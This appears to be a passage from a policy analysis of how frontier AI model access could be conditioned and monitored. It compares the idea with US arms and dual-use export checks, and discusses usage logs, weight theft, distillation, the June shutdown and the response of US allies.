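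When access includes the weights, detecting a breach doesn't stop the damage. In the same example, the damage would continue until an open model matched the stolen copy. Open models are estimated to lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so the total would be between $1.2 million and $2.1 million. The gatekeeper can sue, prosecute or refuse access to future models, which may deter the next recipient but doesn't delete existing copies.

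A possible compromise is to install encrypted weights on secure hardware at the recipient's site, with a key that expires unless the developer renews it. The developer could then end access without hosting the model. But a skilled recipient could attack the machine physically.

### How the US government checks on exports

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers arms exports that need the department's approval. Officials can check a foreign buyer before the department issues a licence, before shipment or after delivery. They confirm that the buyer exists, the order is genuine and the buyer is using and storing the goods as promised. A watch list of about 295,000 names helps them choose cases.

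According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the department began more than 390 checks in fiscal 2025 and closed more than 350, of which 27% were unfavourable. The year before, the firm reported an unfavourable rate of more than a third. Officials pick suspicious cases to check, so these rates don't show how many arms exports go astray overall. An unfavourable result also doesn't always mean that someone diverted a weapon. The most common cause in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, and in nine cases officials couldn't confirm that the foreign party existed.

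The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors weapons that the US government itself transfers to other governments. According to GAO, American officials stationed abroad must make at least one routine check each quarter, which they fit in around other duties. For sensitive items such as missiles and night-vision devices, they must inspect the storage site every year and count the items by serial number. One official told GAO that he always checks the seals on missile containers and examines the missile if a seal is broken.

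BIS checks dual-use goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which deals with Russia and Belarus, explains the steps. A specialist searches export records and intelligence for risky shipments, then notifies the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming. An officer visits the site and recommends one of three ratings:

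- **Favourable:** the recipient is following the licence and the rules
- **Unfavourable:** there are signs of misuse or diversion
- **Unverified:** the officer couldn't complete the check

Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, 38 were unfavourable and 94 unverified, together just under 20%. This combined share is a fairer comparison with Blue Lantern's 27%, which also counts recipients who wouldn't cooperate.

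### What the auditors found

BIS checks only a small share of exports. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that in fiscal 2024 BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, or about one in 10,000. Many of the others were presumably harmless goods, so coverage of the dangerous ones should be better. But BIS also chose its targets haphazardly. In the Russia audit, one specialist searched the past 12 months of transactions while another went back five years, and most specialists didn't know about the official targeting guide or didn't use it.

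Staffing explains some of this. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. Fortune (2024) had reported only 11 export control officers worldwide, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs.

More inspectors wouldn't fix how BIS follows up on its checks. Of 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in BIS's system when the auditors looked. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and BIS's managers didn't know until the auditors told them. In the Russia audit, BIS staff promptly added only 26 of the 94 unverified cases to the watch list that triggers extra scrutiny. They took up to 706 days to add others and never added 15.

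The State Department has similar trouble with possible breaches that the Pentagon passes on. GAO examined 12 cases and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the governments involved while the cases were under investigation. An official responsible for another case, the alleged transfer of a military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, could not remember the case. One US defence official told GAO that staff abroad might not report badly stored night-vision devices for fear of upsetting the host government. An AI company that monitors its own customers has a similar reason not to report their breaches.

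Monitoring is weakest in war zones, where the danger is greatest. Noury (2025) reports that the Pentagon had records for 69% of the sensitive items it was supposed to track in Israel before the war in Gaza, but only 44% in November 2024. War zones are hard to visit, and since 2022 the Pentagon has let recipients in hostile environments count their own weapons and report the result.

An AI programme would start with the advantage of having far fewer trusted recipients to monitor than BIS has shipments. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has roughly 200 organisations, so BIS's 1,840 checks would allow about nine visits to each one a year.

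The bigger problem is that inspectors may find a breach too late. Suppose they visit every recipient once a year on a random date, and each visit has a 50% chance of finding a breach. If a model keeps its lead over open alternatives for only six months, a breach that began on the first day has a 25% chance of being found in that time. Monthly visits would raise this to 98% if each had an independent chance of finding the breach, but Glasswing alone would need 2,400 visits a year. The formal process is even slower. According to the Russia audit, BIS generally needs four to five years to investigate and close a case, by which time the model would be several generations old.

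### What usage logs can add

Hosted access gives the provider a better record of use than an arms inspector has. GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's monitoring could show where a weapon was but was not designed to detect use for an unauthorised purpose. A log of requests and answers is direct evidence of use. It also covers every day rather than the day of a visit, and the provider can search it again after learning of a new kind of misuse.

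Analysts can practically read the logs closely when only a small group has access. If the screening software wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, a public service with 10 million requests a day would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. A trusted programme with 50,000 requests a day would produce 50, which a few analysts could review by hand. They could also compare each request with the project the recipient described.

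Logs show which account made a request, but several people can use one account. A physical security key makes casual sharing harder, though its owner can still run a request for somebody else. Resellers make this problem worse, because hundreds of users may appear to the provider as one customer. The provider can forbid resale, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in some of their tiers, or require the reseller to give each end user a separate identity and let an auditor check a sample. Contractors need the same attention, since outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April partly through a contractor.

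Copying a model's abilities through its answers is harder to spot, because each question may be innocent. The provider has to look at the volume and range of questions, often across accounts that appear unrelated. Limits on each account slow the copying but don't stop it, so the provider also has to look for accounts that share a payment method or behave alike. A successful copy would have neither the original's safeguards nor its logs. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers* doubts that anyone can be sure that advanced closed models will never be copied, and compares them to the encryption methods that the United States tried and failed to contain.

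A provider's log doesn't show what the user does with an answer. A request to find flaws in a company's network looks much the same whether it comes from the company's security team or from someone who has broken in. To tell them apart, the provider may need proof that the user has permission to test that network.

Finally, the logs are sensitive. A security firm's requests may describe flaws that its clients haven't repaired, so a stolen log could be as useful to an attacker as the model. The provider should limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them, even though it will sometimes delete evidence it later needs.

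### What sudden withdrawal costs

The June shutdown took the models away from defenders as well as possible attackers. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that it was hampering legitimate work (Cyber Security News, 2026). Defenders' access matters, according to the Straits Times article, because an attacker with version 5 of a model may be able to break in through a single flaw that the defender's version 4 cannot find.

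The Fable 5 shutdown caused little disruption, and Key (2026) points out in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that the model had been available for only a few days. She expects much worse disruption if a government cuts off a model that banks and public services have built into their systems, and compares it to a failure at a large cloud provider that becomes a lasting policy. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (Atlantic Council, 2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, the US government can suspend developers' main products with little warning.

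Withdrawal can also weaken the assessments. *Locked in*, from the British think tank IPPR, says that the United States has asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI. A government that denies access to such an experienced tester will know less about the models it is trying to control.

Allies have responded by asking for more dependable access. Representative Trahan, who is reworking the FRONTIER Act, wants Australia to have priority and said the administration should not have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that the restriction had shut out foreigners, including Australian security agencies. In early July the European Commission was still negotiating for Mythos and using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime,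 according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reposted Axios report. An official from the United Arab Emirates asked for trusted partners to help set the controls rather than have them imposed. Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that the argument over who gets access stayed out of the formal sessions at NATO's summit in Ankara that month.

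The gatekeeper can't firmly guarantee access, because it has to be able to act on a breach of the conditions. But it could promise an ally that it will cut off access immediately only if that ally's own users breach the conditions or a new danger is discovered in the model, and that it will give several months' notice in all other cases, such as a trade dispute or a change of policy. The ally would then know which risks it can control. In June, foreign users lost access because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in which they had no part.

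### Whether restrictions preserve a lead

The reply to these complaints is that control over access is valuable because others want access. The United States has often kept its best technology from allies. According to the Straits Times article, it sold them the F-35 fighter but kept the F-22 for itself. A country that wants the best models has a reason to tighten its own export controls or join American projects, and every month of delay gives American defenders and companies more time with a better tool.

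In late June, just after the shutdown, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI components, while Washington was restricting their access to the leading models. This is some evidence that the restrictions didn't drive them away, though they may have joined for unrelated reasons.

The same history suggests that such bargaining power weakens over time. The United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear weapons programme after the Second World War, which gave Britain a reason to build a bomb alone. Britain did so, and cooperation resumed in the 1950s once it had developed its own technology. American companies also have a lot to lose, since Anthropic says that 80% of its consumer use is overseas. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that could gain from the change, told Axios that governments would work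 with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't".

RUSI reported soon after the shutdown that companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had announced plans for what they call Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. The European Commission had also announced a package that includes a proposed law to expand the computing infrastructure behind such models. IPPR says that governments worldwide are spending billions to control their own technology.

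The June shutdown probably didn't cause much of this. The Commission couldn't have drafted its package in a few days, and Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February. The British model is also still a plan, and much work remains before it could replace Mythos.

Open-weight models are the quicker substitute for American services, and a shift to them would directly weaken the conditions, because nobody can monitor or cut off a downloaded model. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen was already the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, that Singapore's national AI programme was building on it, and that Huawei was marketing DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. These trends were under way before the shutdown could have had much effect.

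Evidence that customers have left since June is much harder to find. Download figures don't show whether someone has replaced an American service or just tried another model, and the American developers don't publish full figures on their customers abroad. Australia is one of the countries with a grievance, yet its ties with Anthropic may even deepen. Head Topics reported after the November elections that the company was considering Australia, among a handful of countries, as a second location for training its models.
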